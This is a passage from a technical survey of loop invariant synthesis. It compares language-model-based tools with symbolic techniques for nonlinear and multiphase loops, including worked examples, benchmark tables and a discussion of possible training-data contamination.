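- *Loops.* Wei and colleagues describe Clause2Inv's programs, linear and nonlinear together, as 18 lines long on average, with no multiple loops, arrays or pointers. NLA programs average two loops.
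- *Invariants.* The NLA invariants are mostly equations, with up to 13 variables and degrees up to 6. The 50-program suite also needs inequalities, such as x·y ≥ n, which a method that computes only equations cannot express.
- *The test of success.* On the NLA suite, tools had to find the documented invariants, in some cases without a proof. In the 50-program suite, the invariant has to pass all three conditions and prove the assertion.

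The last difference can make the task harder or easier. Proving an assertion is a stricter test than fitting an equation to runs, but proving a weak assertion may require only a small part of the invariants documented for an NLA program.

The two approaches also tend to miss different invariants. For the cube program, solving the recurrences gives all three equations but not n ≤ m. A model may well output n ≤ m, because it resembles the guard, but omit z = 6n + 6. Running both kinds of tool on the same suite would show how often each finds invariants that the other misses.

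### How guesses go wrong

Nobody has published a count of the different errors models make on the nonlinear suite. The evidence consists of case studies and one sample of programs, most of them from outside the suite.

For one loop with several phases, GPT-5.1 identified the phase boundaries correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, writing y = 4x − 16000 for one phase instead of y = 4x − 12000. Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that precise numerical reasoning is still the main source of error. Their example is linear, and a polynomial usually has more coefficients to get wrong.

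A wrong coefficient is at least easy to detect. If a model guesses y = 3n² + 2n + 1 for the cube program, the equation holds on entry, but after one iteration it gives 6 where y is 7. A tool could easily repair the guess by keeping the terms n², n and 1 and, like DIG, calculating their coefficients from the first three states, which gives y = 3n² + 3n + 1. The model would then only have to find the right terms. The model-based tools in the table instead prompt the model for a new formula or combine the clauses they already have.

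*Missing companion clauses.* A model can also state what has to be proved without the facts that the proof depends on. Wei and colleagues examined 50 guesses from their three best models on which verification had timed out. Only seven were false. Nineteen repeated the assertion, and four more nearly did. Another nine were simple bounds that captured little of what the loop does. These programs come from SV-COMP in general, so the proportions may differ for nonlinear loops.

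A program that LORIS could not solve with GPT-4.1 shows how hard it can be to recover from this error. One branch of its loop replaces y with −y, but only if y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. Throughout the loop, z = 10w and y ≤ 100x. The branch therefore never runs, because its conditions would require y > z ≥ 100x ≥ y, which is impossible. The model missed this and proposed clauses that allowed for a negative y. LORIS's feedback pointed out mistakes in individual steps, and the model tried to fix the case of negative y, which never occurs.

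In another failure, the model found a true relation that was inductive only with a further condition. It weakened the relation to a statement about remainders modulo 4 instead of adding the condition. The loop preserved the weaker statement, but that was no longer enough to prove the assertion.

*Missing inequalities.* The clearest example is a version of the extended Euclidean algorithm, which computes the greatest common divisor of x and y and expresses it as a combination of the two:

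```
a = x;  b = y;  p = 1;  q = 0;  r = 0;  s = 1;
while (b != 0) {
    c = a;  k = 0;
    while (c >= b) { c = c - b;  k = k + 1; }
    a = b;  b = c;
    (p, q) = (q, p - q·k);   // both at once
    (r, s) = (s, r - s·k);
}
// to prove: p·x + r·y = a
```

The LORIS paper reports a chat with Google's Gemini 3 Flash about this program, which is not in the single-loop suite because it has nested loops. For the outer loop, the model proposed a = px + ry and b = qx + sy. For the inner loop, it proposed a = kb + c and c ≥ 0.

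The three equations depend on each other. After an outer iteration, the new a is the old b, so the first equation follows from the second. The new b is c, which equals a − kb by the inner loop's equation. Substituting the two outer equations gives (p − qk)x + (r − sk)y, as the second equation requires. The model had therefore found all the equations the proof needs.

Frama-C nevertheless rejected c ≥ 0. The inner loop starts with c = a, and no clause guaranteed that a ≥ 0. When the researchers requested a proof, the model's proof used c = 0, the value at the start of the program, although each outer iteration sets c to a. After they pointed this out, the model added a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 to the outer loop's invariant. Both hold on entry if the inputs are not negative. Each iteration preserves them because the new a is the old b and the new b is c. With these clauses, Frama-C could verify the program.

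With unbounded integers, this assertion does not depend on the repair. The three equations are inductive without any bound and imply the assertion, so Houdini could have deleted c ≥ 0 and kept the rest. The bounds would matter for a proof that the algorithm terminates. But the assertion in the square root program needs the inequality a² ≤ n, which Houdini cannot add because it only deletes candidates.

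### Integer division with one short equation

Nonlinear invariants are usually harder for a solver to check than linear ones, but *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a nonlinear equation makes verification much faster. The example is a version of Cohen's division program (cohendiv) with both inputs at most 50. In the inner loop, a starts at 1 and b starts at the divisor y, and each iteration doubles both. The program asserts r ≥ 2ya after checking that r ≥ 2b.

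UAutomizer took 214.28 seconds to verify the program without help. The invariant it found for the inner loop has 18 cases, each of which fixes a at a power of two and b at the same multiple of y, for example a = 16 and b = 16y. The list of cases is finite only because the inputs are limited, which keeps a from growing beyond 32.

Pinto and colleagues trained a small language model for this task, based on Qwen3-8B, and it returned the equation a·y = b. This equation covers all the cases and would hold for inputs of any size. It is inductive without any other clause, because doubling a and b doubles both sides. Combined with r ≥ 2b, it directly implies the assertion. Verification was almost 40 times as fast, taking 5.39 seconds including the model's response time. Without the training, Qwen3-8B gave an incorrect invariant.

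### Training on simplified invariants

The training data for this model came from UAutomizer, whose invariants are correct but often long and hard to read. Wei and colleagues had already trained Qwen2.5-7B on such invariants, which they got by running UAutomizer on new programs that GPT-4o had modelled on those in SV-COMP. Training raised the number of verified invariants only from 419 to 431 on their 866 test programs.

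Pinto and colleagues suspected that the form of the invariants was the problem. Their method, WONDA, starts from the same training programs and rewrites the invariants before training:

1. A program cleans up each invariant. It removes clauses that are always true, such as n ≤ n, along with unnecessary brackets and conversions between number types.
2. If the result still has 20 characters or more, a larger language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, proposes four simpler versions. Its instructions suggest replacing lists of values with ranges, taking out repeated conditions, and looking for an equation that covers all the cases.
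3. UAutomizer tests every version with Quokka's two queries, and WONDA discards those that fail either test. The others receive a higher grade if they also make verification faster.
4. The small model is trained to produce the surviving invariants when given the program and a marked loop.

One of their examples is a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y ≤ 0. UAutomizer's invariant was 603 characters long and had 21 cases. Kimi K2 Thinking reduced it to 5x + 3y = 300, which made verification twice as fast.

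The simplified version may be weaker than the original, stronger or simply different, since UAutomizer checks it again. Of 11,980 proposed versions, 6,584 passed both tests. Adding short invariants that needed no rewriting and removing overlong examples left 7,284 examples for training and validation.

Pinto and colleagues trained models on the raw invariants, the cleaned-up ones and the simplified ones to see which step helped. They tested the models on 123 loops from 72 programs that take UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. The table gives the percentage of guesses that UAutomizer proved correct, followed in brackets by the percentage that made verification faster.

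| Model | Untrained | Raw | Cleaned up | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5 (12.2) | 18.7 (8.9) | 23.3 (9.8) | 27.9 (14.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 (11.1) | 29.3 (13.6) | 33.1 (12.7) | 44.4 (24.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 (10.8) | 29.9 (11.5) | 30.1 (13.0) | 42.8 (21.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 (5.4) | 31.2 (14.9) | 36.3 (14.1) | 45.5 (18.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 (7.3) | 17.1 (6.5) | 24.9 (10.0) | 31.4 (16.0) |

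Training on raw invariants made two of the five models worse. It also led to more syntax errors, and the share of syntactically valid answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 99.2% to 81.3%. Training on simplified invariants brought the largest gains in most cases, but simplification was not the only change. Pinto and colleagues started with 4,000 raw invariants, so the simplified set is also larger, and a much more capable model wrote its rewritten examples.

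GPT-5.2 was still far more accurate, with 72.4% of its guesses correct, but a trained model can save as much time because it answers faster. Pinto and colleagues calculated the average time when UAutomizer runs on each program with and without the guess in parallel, using whichever result comes first. Without any guesses, the average was 193 seconds. It was 163.4 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 162.9 with a trained Qwen3-14B, a difference well within the variation between runs. Excluding the models' response times, the averages were 155.6 seconds with GPT-5.2 and 162.1 with Qwen3-14B.

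These results cover all kinds of loops, and Pinto and colleagues give no separate score for nonlinear ones. They even advised Kimi K2 Thinking to use linear formulas, on the grounds that verifiers struggle with products such as x·y. The division program shows that a trained model can still find a useful product, but not how often.

### Whether the models already knew the answers

The division program is a textbook example, so a model may have seen it and its invariants in training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that SV-COMP programs may be in the models' training data, but they argue that this does not reveal the answers, because the public collection does not include the correct invariants.

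This argument is weaker for the classic nonlinear programs because *DigBench* publishes the NLA suite with its documented invariants. Nguyen, Antonopoulos and colleagues also give b = ya for Cohen's division, the same equation that the trained Qwen3-8B returned. The SV-COMP repository keeps these programs in the nla-digbench directory, which *DrNLA* (2023) cites.

Memory alone does not explain the division result, because Qwen3-8B had learned from the same general data before the special training and gave a wrong answer. The special training could still have helped the model recall an equation it had seen, or could have included a program very similar to the test program. Wei and colleagues drew the seeds for the training programs from SV-COMP files outside their test set, but two files may contain the same algorithm with different input limits.

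Wang and colleagues offer a different argument against memorisation. The same model solved fewer multiphase programs when they removed parts of CLOVER, which suggests that it was not just reproducing memorised solutions. But more candidates and better repairs would also help a model that had only partly memorised an answer. Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out contamination.

None of these evaluations tests the models on renamed or altered versions of the nonlinear programs. Changing a constant would be a harder test than renaming the variables, since a model could still recognise the algorithm under new names. If the last line of the cube program added 12 to z instead of 6, the first two iterations would still give x = 1 and x = 8, but the third would give 33 instead of 27. The correct equations would be z = 12n + 6, y = 6n² + 1 and x = 2n³ − 3n² + 2n. The recurrences would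 be no harder to solve, but a model that relied on memory would probably answer x = n³.

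## Why some loops need "or" in the invariant, and how program analysis finds it

A single set of equations describes the cube program from start to finish, because every iteration does the same thing. Other loops change their behaviour partway. Sharma, Dillig and colleagues, in *Simplifying Loop Invariant Generation Using Splitter Predicates*, take their main example from a 2007 paper by Gulwani and Jojic:

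```
// before the loop: x = 0, y = 50
while (x <= 99) {
    x = x + 1;
    if (x >= 51) { y = y + 1; }
}
// to prove: y = 100
```

For the first 50 iterations only x grows. After that x and y grow together, and both end at 100.

No invariant made of linear inequalities joined only by "and" can prove this. The program reaches the states (x, y) = (0, 50) and (100, 100), so such an invariant must hold at both, and therefore also at their midpoint (50, 75), which the program never reaches. From (50, 75), each of the remaining 50 iterations adds 1 to y, and the loop ends at (100, 125). Every iteration must preserve the invariant, so it also holds at (100, 125) and cannot imply y = 100.

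The convex hull of a set of states is the smallest set that contains those states and the whole line segment between any two of its own points. For this loop's reachable states, it is the triangle with corners (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 100). The triangle implies the assertion, because its only point with x = 100 is (100, 100), but the loop does not preserve it. One iteration takes (50, 75), which is in the triangle, to (51, 76), which is outside it because the top edge is at y = 75.5 when x = 51.

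An invariant with two cases works:

(0 ≤ x ≤ 50 and y = 50) or (50 ≤ x ≤ 100 and y = x)

On entry, x = 0 and y = 50 satisfy the left-hand case. If x ≤ 49 in that case, one iteration raises x to at most 50 and leaves y at 50. The state x = y = 50 belongs to both cases, and from there each iteration adds 1 to both variables, which preserves y = x. At exit x is at least 100, so only the right-hand case can hold, which gives x = y = 100.

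Loops that need "or" are a minority. Sharma and colleagues found nine among the 95 loops of OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login. In eight of them, the outcome of a test in the loop body changes a fixed number of times, often because the first iteration differs from the rest. The ninth alternates between two behaviours. *Succinct Representations for Abstract Interpretation* (Henry, Monniaux and Moy, 2012) points out that even a plain counting loop can need "or". If i starts at 0 and goes up while i < n, then 0 ≤ i ≤ n holds only if n is not negative. Otherwise i stays at 0, above n.

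### What convex hulls lose

An analysis over intervals or polyhedra follows both branches of an "if" and then has to merge the results into their convex hull, or the nearest thing to it that the domain can express. Henry and colleagues give the example of a variable that lies between −2 and −1 after one branch and between 1 and 2 after the other. The merged interval runs from −2 to 2 and contains 0, so the analysis can no longer show that dividing by the variable is safe.

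The analysis also loses precision at loops. It cannot follow every iteration, so it uses widening, which drops any bound that keeps changing. In the example, x goes from 0 to 1 in the first iteration, and widening drops the upper bound on x. The analysis must then allow for x being 50 or more, which makes the increment of y possible. After further rounds, it drops the upper bound on y too, and the only remaining bound on y is y ≥ 50.

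The analysis then runs the loop body again from this larger set to recover some of the lost bounds, a step called narrowing. Any state with x = 100 comes just after y was incremented, so y ≥ 51 there. Merging these states with those where y = 50 produces a hull whose lower edge runs from (50, 50) to (100, 51). That edge allows y = 50.98 at x = 99, so another round raises the bound at x = 100 to 51.98. Interproc, a standard analyser, stops at this bound, which Sharma and colleagues report as 50y ≥ 2599 at loop exit. This is far too weak to prove y = 100.

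Some tools can prove the assertion by handling the values of x one at a time. Sharma and colleagues note that Slam and Blast, two verifiers that add a new condition after each failed proof attempt, add x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and need 100 attempts. The number of attempts grows with the loop's limit, and this method doesn't produce a general statement about the two phases.

### Keeping the cases apart

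The obvious remedy is to keep a finite set of polyhedra instead of merging them into one. According to *Static Analysis in Disjunctive Numerical Domains*, by Sankaranarayanan, Ivancic and colleagues, this can require exponentially more computation than analysis with single polyhedra. Each "if" can double the number of polyhedra, so a loop body with 20 "if" statements in a row can produce more than a million.

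Widening also becomes harder, because the analysis must decide which polyhedra to compare. In the example, comparing (52, 52) with (51, 51) suggests y = x, which is right. If the analysis instead merges (51, 51) with the states where y = 50, it gets a single hull again. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella published general methods for widening such sets in 2006. An analysis can also cap the number of polyhedra in the set, which limits the number of cases.

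Trace partitioning groups states by how the program reached them, for instance by the branch that the last iteration took, and merges states only within a group. Astrée, an analyser for large safety-critical programs, uses this technique. In the example, grouping by the last branch gives one group with y = 50 and another with y = x. The number of cases is the number of groups, which depends on heuristics or on the user. Sharma and colleagues object that the method of Mauborgne and Rival (2005) is not fully automatic, because the user must indicate where to partition. Partitioning does not help if the groups are based on the wrong part of a run's history.

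In *The Reachability-Bound Problem*, Gulwani and Zuleger (2010) needed disjunctive invariants to bound how often a program visits a given line. According to Henry and colleagues, the method treats each path through the loop body separately and keeps a fixed number of polyhedra, one per case. A table maps each combination of case and path to the case that receives the resulting states.

A simple table assigns each state to a case based only on the path just taken. The example has two paths, "skip" and "increment". The "skip" case starts with x = 0 and y = 50, and grows to 0 ≤ x ≤ 50 with y = 50. From x = 50, the "increment" path leads to x = 51 and y = 51. This state starts the "increment" case, which grows to 51 ≤ x ≤ 100 with y = x. The "skip" path cannot follow because x is already too large. The two cases joined by "or" form an inductive invariant.

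Listing every path would again be exponential, so Henry and colleagues have an SMT solver look for a path that leads from a state inside the current invariant to one outside it. The analysis considers only the paths the solver returns and ends when no such path remains.

Their tool, PAGAI, also fills in the table as it goes. It adds new states to an existing case if the convex hull of the two contains nothing extra. Otherwise it opens a new case, up to a limit, after which all further states go into the last case. This rule can go wrong in the example, where the hull of (51, 51) and the states from (0, 50) to (50, 50) contains no other integer point, so a test over the integers would merge them. PAGAI keeps each table entry once it has computed it, so both paths would then lead to a single polyhedron, which cannot prove the assertion.

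Henry and colleagues compared an analysis with disjunctive invariants to a standard one on nine open-source packages. The disjunctive analysis took about 3 times as long on grep, a text search tool, and 35 times as long on LAPACK, a linear algebra library. For LAPACK's 954,000 lines, the time rose from 5 minutes to almost 3 hours. But the invariants were more precise in many places.

### Splitting the loop in two

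Sharma and colleagues change the program and leave the analysis as it is. They look for a splitter predicate, a condition that stays true once it has become true, for as long as the loop runs. A useful one also settles the outcome of a test in the loop body. For the example, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes what must hold at the loop head for the test x ≥ 51 to succeed after x has gone up by 1. The answer is x ≥ 50.
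2. It checks that the test fails whenever this condition is false. If x ≤ 49, then x + 1 ≤ 50, so it does.
3. It checks that an iteration never makes the condition false again while the loop continues. Since x only grows, this holds too.

The algorithm can now replace the loop with two simpler ones:

```
while (x <= 49)            { x = x + 1; }
while (x >= 50 && x <= 99) { x = x + 1;  y = y + 1; }
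```

Neither loop needs "or", because y = 50 in the upper loop and y = x in the lower one. Interproc finds both equations and proves the assertion. The condition x ≥ 61 also stays true once it becomes true, but splitting there would not help, because the upper loop would still contain both phases.

On 13 test programs, Interproc proved every assertion in 3 programs before splitting and in 12 afterwards. InvGen, a template-based tool, went from 8 to 13, and its time on one program fell from 417 seconds to less than one. Finding the splits took at most 90 milliseconds. But Sharma and colleagues chose the programs as examples of loops with phases, and wrote some of the variants themselves to show the benefit of splitting, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary code.

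The number of loops after splitting depends on how often the tests change their outcome. The algorithm handles tests whose outcome changes once, the only kind Sharma and colleagues had seen in practice. A test that fails, succeeds for a while and then fails again has no splitter of this kind.

A phase can also depend on something that the loop never tests. The full version of the loop from Wang and colleagues is an example. The variables x and w start at 0, y and z have any values with y > z, and the loop may stop at any time:

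```
while (unknown()) {
    if (x < z) { w = w + 1; }
    else       { w = w - 2; }
    x = x + 1;
}
// to prove: if x > y + z, then w ≤ 0
```

Splitting at x ≥ z removes the test, but the part with x ≥ z still needs two cases, depending on whether z is positive, which no line of the program checks. If z is positive, w = 3z − 2x, as in the simplified version. If z is zero or negative, w falls from the start, so w = −2x.

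One case is not enough even after the split, by the midpoint argument. The program can reach x = 0, y = 1, z = −100, w = 0, and also x = 100, y = 101, z = 100, w = 100. Halfway between them is x = 50, y = 51, z = 0, w = 50. Two iterations from there, x = 52 and w = 46. The assertion fails because x > y + z but w is still positive.

### Moving the invariant away from the loop head

An induction over iterations needs a statement somewhere on every path around the loop, but not necessarily at the loop head. *Program Analysis as Constraint Solving* (Gulwani, Srivastava and Venkatesan, 2008) puts a separate statement on each path through the body. In the example, the statement just before the line that increments y is y = x − 1 and 51 ≤ x ≤ 100. On the path that skips this line, it is y = 50 and 1 ≤ x ≤ 50. The two statements fit together because the iteration after x = y = 50 reaches the increment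 of y with x = 51 and y = 50.

Gulwani and colleagues prove that if statements of a given form work anywhere in the loop, then statements of that form also work with one on each path. But this placement needs a statement for every path, and the number of paths can again double with every "if". Placing the statements differently does not help with Wang and colleagues' loop, because a single path there has two cases.

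### Templates with a fixed number of cases

If the statement stays at the loop head, a template can include the "or". Gulwani and colleagues use templates with a limited number of cases and of inequalities in each case. The user sets these limits, or the tool raises them step by step until it finds a solution. If a template has too many cases, the solver can make the extra ones false. Their introductory example needs two cases with one inequality each:

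```
// before the loop: x = -50, y has any value
while (x < 0) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
// to prove: y > 0
```

The invariant is x < 0 or y > 0. It holds on entry because x = −50, and at exit x ≥ 0, so y > 0. For preservation, Farkas' lemma works by contradiction. Suppose that an iteration starts with x < 0 and leads to a state that satisfies neither case. For integers, this means

−x − 1 ≥ 0, x + y ≥ 0 and −y − 1 ≥ 0.

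Adding the three inequalities gives −2 ≥ 0, which is impossible. In general, the tool must find both the template's coefficients and the multipliers applied to the inequalities before adding them. It writes these unknowns as binary numbers of fixed length and passes the problem to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

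The problem grows quickly with the number of cases. The invariant for the loop that ends at y = 100 fits a template with two cases of four inequalities each, which has 24 unknown coefficients. To show that a new state satisfies at least one case, the tool takes every pair of inequalities, one from each case, and proves that the state can't violate both. That takes 4 × 4 = 16 applications of the lemma for each path and each starting case. With three cases of four inequalities, it would take 64.

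Farkas' lemma also allows variables to take fractional values, so it cannot show, for example, that no integer satisfies both 3x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1, because some fractions do. Gulwani and colleagues report that this limitation never mattered on their test programs, but it could matter for a loop that depends on whether a number is odd or even.

### Shapes that contain "or" already

Some abstract domains can express certain cases without listing them. In the loop that ends at y = 100, y is always the larger of x and 50, so the invariant is

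y = max(x, 50) and 0 ≤ x ≤ 100.

In 2008, Allamigeon, Gaubert and Goubault introduced max-plus polyhedra, a domain for such relations. Each inequality compares two maxima, and each term inside a maximum is a constant or a variable plus a constant. With n variables, a maximum has at most n + 1 terms, so the domain itself limits the number of cases. A max-plus polyhedron need not contain the midpoint of two of its points, so it can exclude (50, 75).

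The domain can describe variables that stay constant or move in step, but it does not allow terms like 2x, so it cannot describe w = 3z − 2x in Wang and colleagues' loop. The analysis can also require a lot of computation, because describing such a set by its corner points may take exponentially many of them.

### Learning the cases from states

Garg, Neider and colleagues (2016) use a learner that determines the number of cases from the data. It builds a decision tree from the three kinds of counterexample (states to admit, states to exclude, and before-and-after pairs). Each inner node tests an inequality, and each leaf is marked "admit" or "exclude". Each "admit" leaf gives one case of the invariant, made up of the tests on the path to it.

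For the loop that ends at y = 100, a suitable tree first tests x ≤ 50. If the test holds, further tests admit only y = 50; otherwise they admit only y = x with x ≤ 100. The learner finds this split only after the checker has returned states on both sides of x = 50, because until then a simpler tree fits the data equally well.

When the learner marks a leaf "admit", it must also admit the second state of every pair whose first state belongs to that leaf. Conversely, if it excludes the second state of a pair, it must also exclude the first. For example, one pair leads from (50, 75) to (51, 76), and further pairs lead on to (100, 125), which violates the assertion, so the learner has to exclude the whole chain.

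The tests limit what the tree can express. Garg and colleagues mainly use inequalities in one or two variables with coefficients of 1 or −1, and the learner chooses the constants from the data. When the true boundary has another form, the tree needs many small leaves to approximate it, or the learner keeps adding leaves and never finishes.

### Attaching a condition to a failed guess

ImplCheck, the tool that Riley and Fedyukovich (2022), in *Multi-Phase Invariant Synthesis*, present, writes each case as an implication. If a candidate fails Houdini's test, ImplCheck does not discard it straight away. It looks for a phase guard, a condition that describes one phase of the loop, and tests the weaker claim that the candidate holds whenever the guard does. For the loop that ends at y = 100, the result would be

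(if x ≤ 49, then y = 50) and (if x ≥ 50, then y = x) and x ≤ 100.

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so each implication still contains an "or". But the implications are separate clauses, so Houdini can delete one and keep another.

ImplCheck gets the guards from the program. An SMT solver supplies one possible iteration, such as the step from (0, 50) to (1, 50). ImplCheck collects the conditions in the loop body that are true in this step, here x + 1 ≤ 50, and eliminates the new values of the variables, which leaves x ≤ 49. It then queries the solver for an iteration that this guard does not cover and derives the guard x ≥ 50 in the same way. Both guards leave out the loop's own condition, x ≤ 99. Together they cover every iteration, so the loop has two phases. The number of cases therefore depends on the conditions in the code and is always finite.

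Next, ImplCheck arranges the guards in a tree that shows which phase can follow which. It builds this tree from the program, not from sample states as Garg and colleagues do. Building the tree takes exponential time in the worst case, but it took less than a second in Riley and Fedyukovich's tests.

Their main example has a test that succeeds only in the middle of a run:

```
// before the loop: x = 0, z = 0, y has any value
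while (unknown()) {
    if (y == x / 1000) { z = z + 1; }   // integer division
    x = x + 1;
}
// to prove: if y > 0 and x > 1000(y + 1), then z = 1000
```

If y = 5, z stays at 0 until x reaches 5,000, rises with x until x = 6,000, and then stays at 1,000. ImplCheck finds z = 0 for the first phase, z = x − 1000y for the second and z = 1000 for the third. Ten other tools failed to find the invariant within an hour.

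ImplCheck finds the middle equation by fitting coefficients to states, much as DIG does. Running 5,000 iterations first would be slow, so ImplCheck has the SMT solver produce a run of about ten iterations that starts just before the phase begins. Riley and Fedyukovich call this fast-forwarding. The states (x, y, z) = (5001, 5, 1), (5002, 5, 2) and (5003, 5, 3) are enough to suggest z = x − 1000y. The solver must start from a state that satisfies everything ImplCheck has already proved, including z = 0 for the previous phase. Otherwise it could choose an unreachable state, and the fitted equation would be useless.

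The guards from the code distinguish y > x/1000, y = x/1000 and y < x/1000, but this is not quite sufficient here. If y is negative, the loop starts in the last of these phases and z never reaches 1,000. ImplCheck therefore works out what must be true on entry for the run to begin in the phase with z = 0. It finds y > 0 and adds this condition to the guards of that phase and the later ones. The same step finds the hidden condition in Wang and colleagues' loop, that z must be positive for a run to begin with x < z when x = 0.

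Riley and Fedyukovich tested ImplCheck on 54 multiphase programs with a five-minute limit. It solved 44, compared with 28 for FreqHorn, the tool it extends, and 25 for Eldarica. Fast-forwarding contributed most. ImplCheck solved 40 programs when it used fast-forwarding and moved only from earlier phases to later ones, but 33 when it instead calculated each phase's equation from the previous one by eliminating variables. On 277 more general programs, ImplCheck solved 244 and FreqHorn solved 237, a much smaller difference.

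### Alternating and random branches

Loops that switch back and forth are a different problem for these methods. Riley and Fedyukovich give an example in which x and y start at 0 and x goes up to 20,000. Each iteration adds 1 to x, and also adds 1 to y if the old x was even. At the end, y should be 10,000. ImplCheck takes its guards from the test for evenness and finds that x = 2y when x is even and x = 2y − 1 when x is odd.

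Sharma and colleagues' splitting fails on such a loop because the test changes its outcome in every iteration. A decision tree with only the usual inequalities would need about 10,000 leaves, since no leaf can cover more than two reachable states without also including a wrong one. Grouping states by the last path taken works, because x = 2y − 1 holds after a step from an even x and x = 2y holds after a step from an odd x.

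This loop doesn't need "or". The inequalities 2y − 1 ≤ x ≤ 2y are inductive for integers. If x is even, x cannot equal 2y − 1, so x = 2y, and the next state satisfies x = 2y − 1. If x is odd, x cannot equal 2y, so x = 2y − 1, and the next state satisfies x = 2y. When x = 20,000, the inequalities imply y = 10,000. An analysis that calculates with fractions cannot prove that they are inductive, because its polyhedra also contain the points between the two lines.

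Random choices cause the opposite problem for ImplCheck. Suppose x starts at 1, each iteration sets it to 1 or −1 at random, and the program asserts x ≠ 0. The invariant has to be "x = 1 or x = −1", since any linear inequalities that allow both values also allow 0. But either branch is possible from every state, so both phase guards are "true", and attaching them to a failed candidate changes nothing. There is also no predicate to split on. Grouping states by the last branch taken solves this loop, because the groups depend on what the program has just done, not on what it will do next.

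## How models do on loops with several phases

The first sign that models struggle with "or" came from the 71 programs that Loopy failed to solve with GPT-4 in 2023. Kamath and colleagues examined them by hand. They wrote down the simplest sufficient invariant they could find for each program and sorted the programs by what that invariant needs:

| What the simplest invariant needs | Programs |
|---|---|
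| An "or" | 44 |
| A more precise clause than the model gave | 9 |
| A clause with at least three variables | 5 |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 3 |
| Nothing more (the model was right, but Frama-C rejected its answer) | 10 |

The 44 programs in the top row include loops with several phases and programs whose assertion depends on whether the loop runs at all. This is one of the loops with phases:

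```
// before the loop: x = 0, y = 0, flag = 0
while (flag < 1) {
    if (y < 0)    { flag = 1; }
    if (flag < 1) { x = x + 1; }
    if (x < 50)   { y = y + 1; }
    else          { y = y - 1; }
}
// to prove: x = 99 and y = -2
```

Both variables climb to 49 together. Then x keeps rising while y falls, until x = 99 and y = −1. The last iteration sets the flag, leaves x alone and lowers y once more. An invariant with three cases proves the assertion:

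- flag = 0, 0 ≤ x ≤ 49 and y = x
- flag = 0, 50 ≤ x ≤ 99 and y = 98 − x
- flag = 1, x = 99 and y = −2

The constant in the middle case is easy to get wrong. It is 98 because the iteration that raises x to 50 also lowers y from 49 to 48.

A guessed invariant that needs a more precise clause can be much closer to a proof. For one program, GPT-4 found y = z and x ≤ y, but the assertion was x = y and y = z. Replacing x ≤ y with x = y would have completed the proof.

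Kamath and colleagues warn that the table does not show what models cannot do, since models solved other programs in every category. They sorted only the failures, so the table also does not give the failure rate for programs that need "or".

### Scores on 54 multiphase programs

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test, using the tools from their nonlinear comparison on 54 multiphase programs from the repository of CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers of constrained Horn clauses. They again used GPT-5.1 and a limit of 600 seconds per program. For comparison, the table also shows the share of the 50 nonlinear programs that each tool solved. Times and costs are averages for solved programs.

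| Tool | Multiphase programs solved | Share | Share of nonlinear suite | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | 35 | 65% | 88% | 167 s | $0.23 |
| PAL2Inv | 29 | 54% | 30% | 104 s | $0.17 |
| LaM4Inv | 25 | 46% | 62% | 113 s | $0.71 |
| ImplCheck (no model) | 22 | 41% | 10% | 9 s | |
| Clause2Inv | 20 | 37% | 76% | 52 s | $0.02 |
| Eldarica (no model) | 20 | 37% | 22% | 95 s | |
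| UAutomizer (no model) | 19 | 35% | 58% | 23 s | |
| LORIS | 18 | 33% | 86% | 200 s | $0.22 |
| CPAchecker (no model) | 4 | 7% | 22% | 4 s | |

Three older tools that train their own neural networks solved at most five programs.

The tools rank very differently on these loops than on nonlinear ones. LORIS came within one program of CLOVER on the nonlinear suite but solves only about half as many programs as CLOVER here. PAL2Inv, the weakest model-based tool on the nonlinear suite, comes second.

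LaM4Inv solved more programs than Clause2Inv, even though it joins clauses only with "and". The model can still write an "or" inside a clause, and Wang and colleagues mention such a clause when they describe LaM4Inv's attempt at one loop. Some loops with several branches also don't need an "or".

Wang and colleagues report one count per tool, so a difference of one or two programs means little. Even CLOVER's six-program lead over PAL2Inv could shrink in repeated runs. As on the nonlinear suite, UAutomizer and CPAchecker are credited with solving a program only if their exported invariant passes a separate check with Z3, so they may have proved more programs than the table shows.

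ImplCheck's score is the hardest to interpret. It solved half as many programs here as in Riley and Fedyukovich's own 2022 evaluation, where it solved 44 of 54 in half the time. Eldarica's score also fell, from 25 to 20. Both suites have 54 programs and may overlap, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss why the scores differ. If the programs are largely the same, a symbolic tool had already solved more of them in 2022 than CLOVER did with GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues' finding that CLOVER solves 59% more programs than the best symbolic tool is therefore uncertain.

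### Dividing the task by branch

CLOVER and PAL2Inv both list the paths through the loop body before they prompt the model, but they differ in how much of the invariant the model has to assemble.

According to Wang and colleagues, PAL2Inv runs its abstract-domain analysis, then asks the model once for simple statements about every path, each without "and" or "or". A symbolic procedure combines these statements and uses counterexamples to rule out bad combinations.

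This can go wrong in the paper's own example, the loop with y > z in which w rises by 1 while x < z and then falls by 2. For the path with x ≥ z, the model might supply the equations w = 3z − 2x and w = −2x, and the conditions z > 0 and z ≤ 0. The procedure must attach z > 0 to the equation that contains 3z and z ≤ 0 to the other, but the path does not show which condition belongs to which equation. If the procedure joins the two equations with "or" and leaves out the conditions, the invariant allows states that the program never reaches.

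CLOVER makes a separate request for each path, and the model returns complete formulas:

1. The model proposes five formulas for each path and five for the case in which the loop ends.
2. After each path, CLOVER extends its partial combinations with the new formulas. The model scores the results, for instance on whether the formulas are consistent and say anything substantial, and CLOVER keeps the best five.
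3. CLOVER joins the formulas of each finished combination with "or", and Z3 tests the three conditions.
4. If every combination fails, the model picks the most promising one. CLOVER uses the counterexample to identify the faulty formula and prompts the model to rewrite only that formula.

For the loop with w, one of the combinations was:

- when the loop ends: x ≥ z and w ≤ 0
- while x < z: y > z, x ≤ z and w = x
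- once x ≥ z: y > z, x ≥ z and w = −2(x − z)

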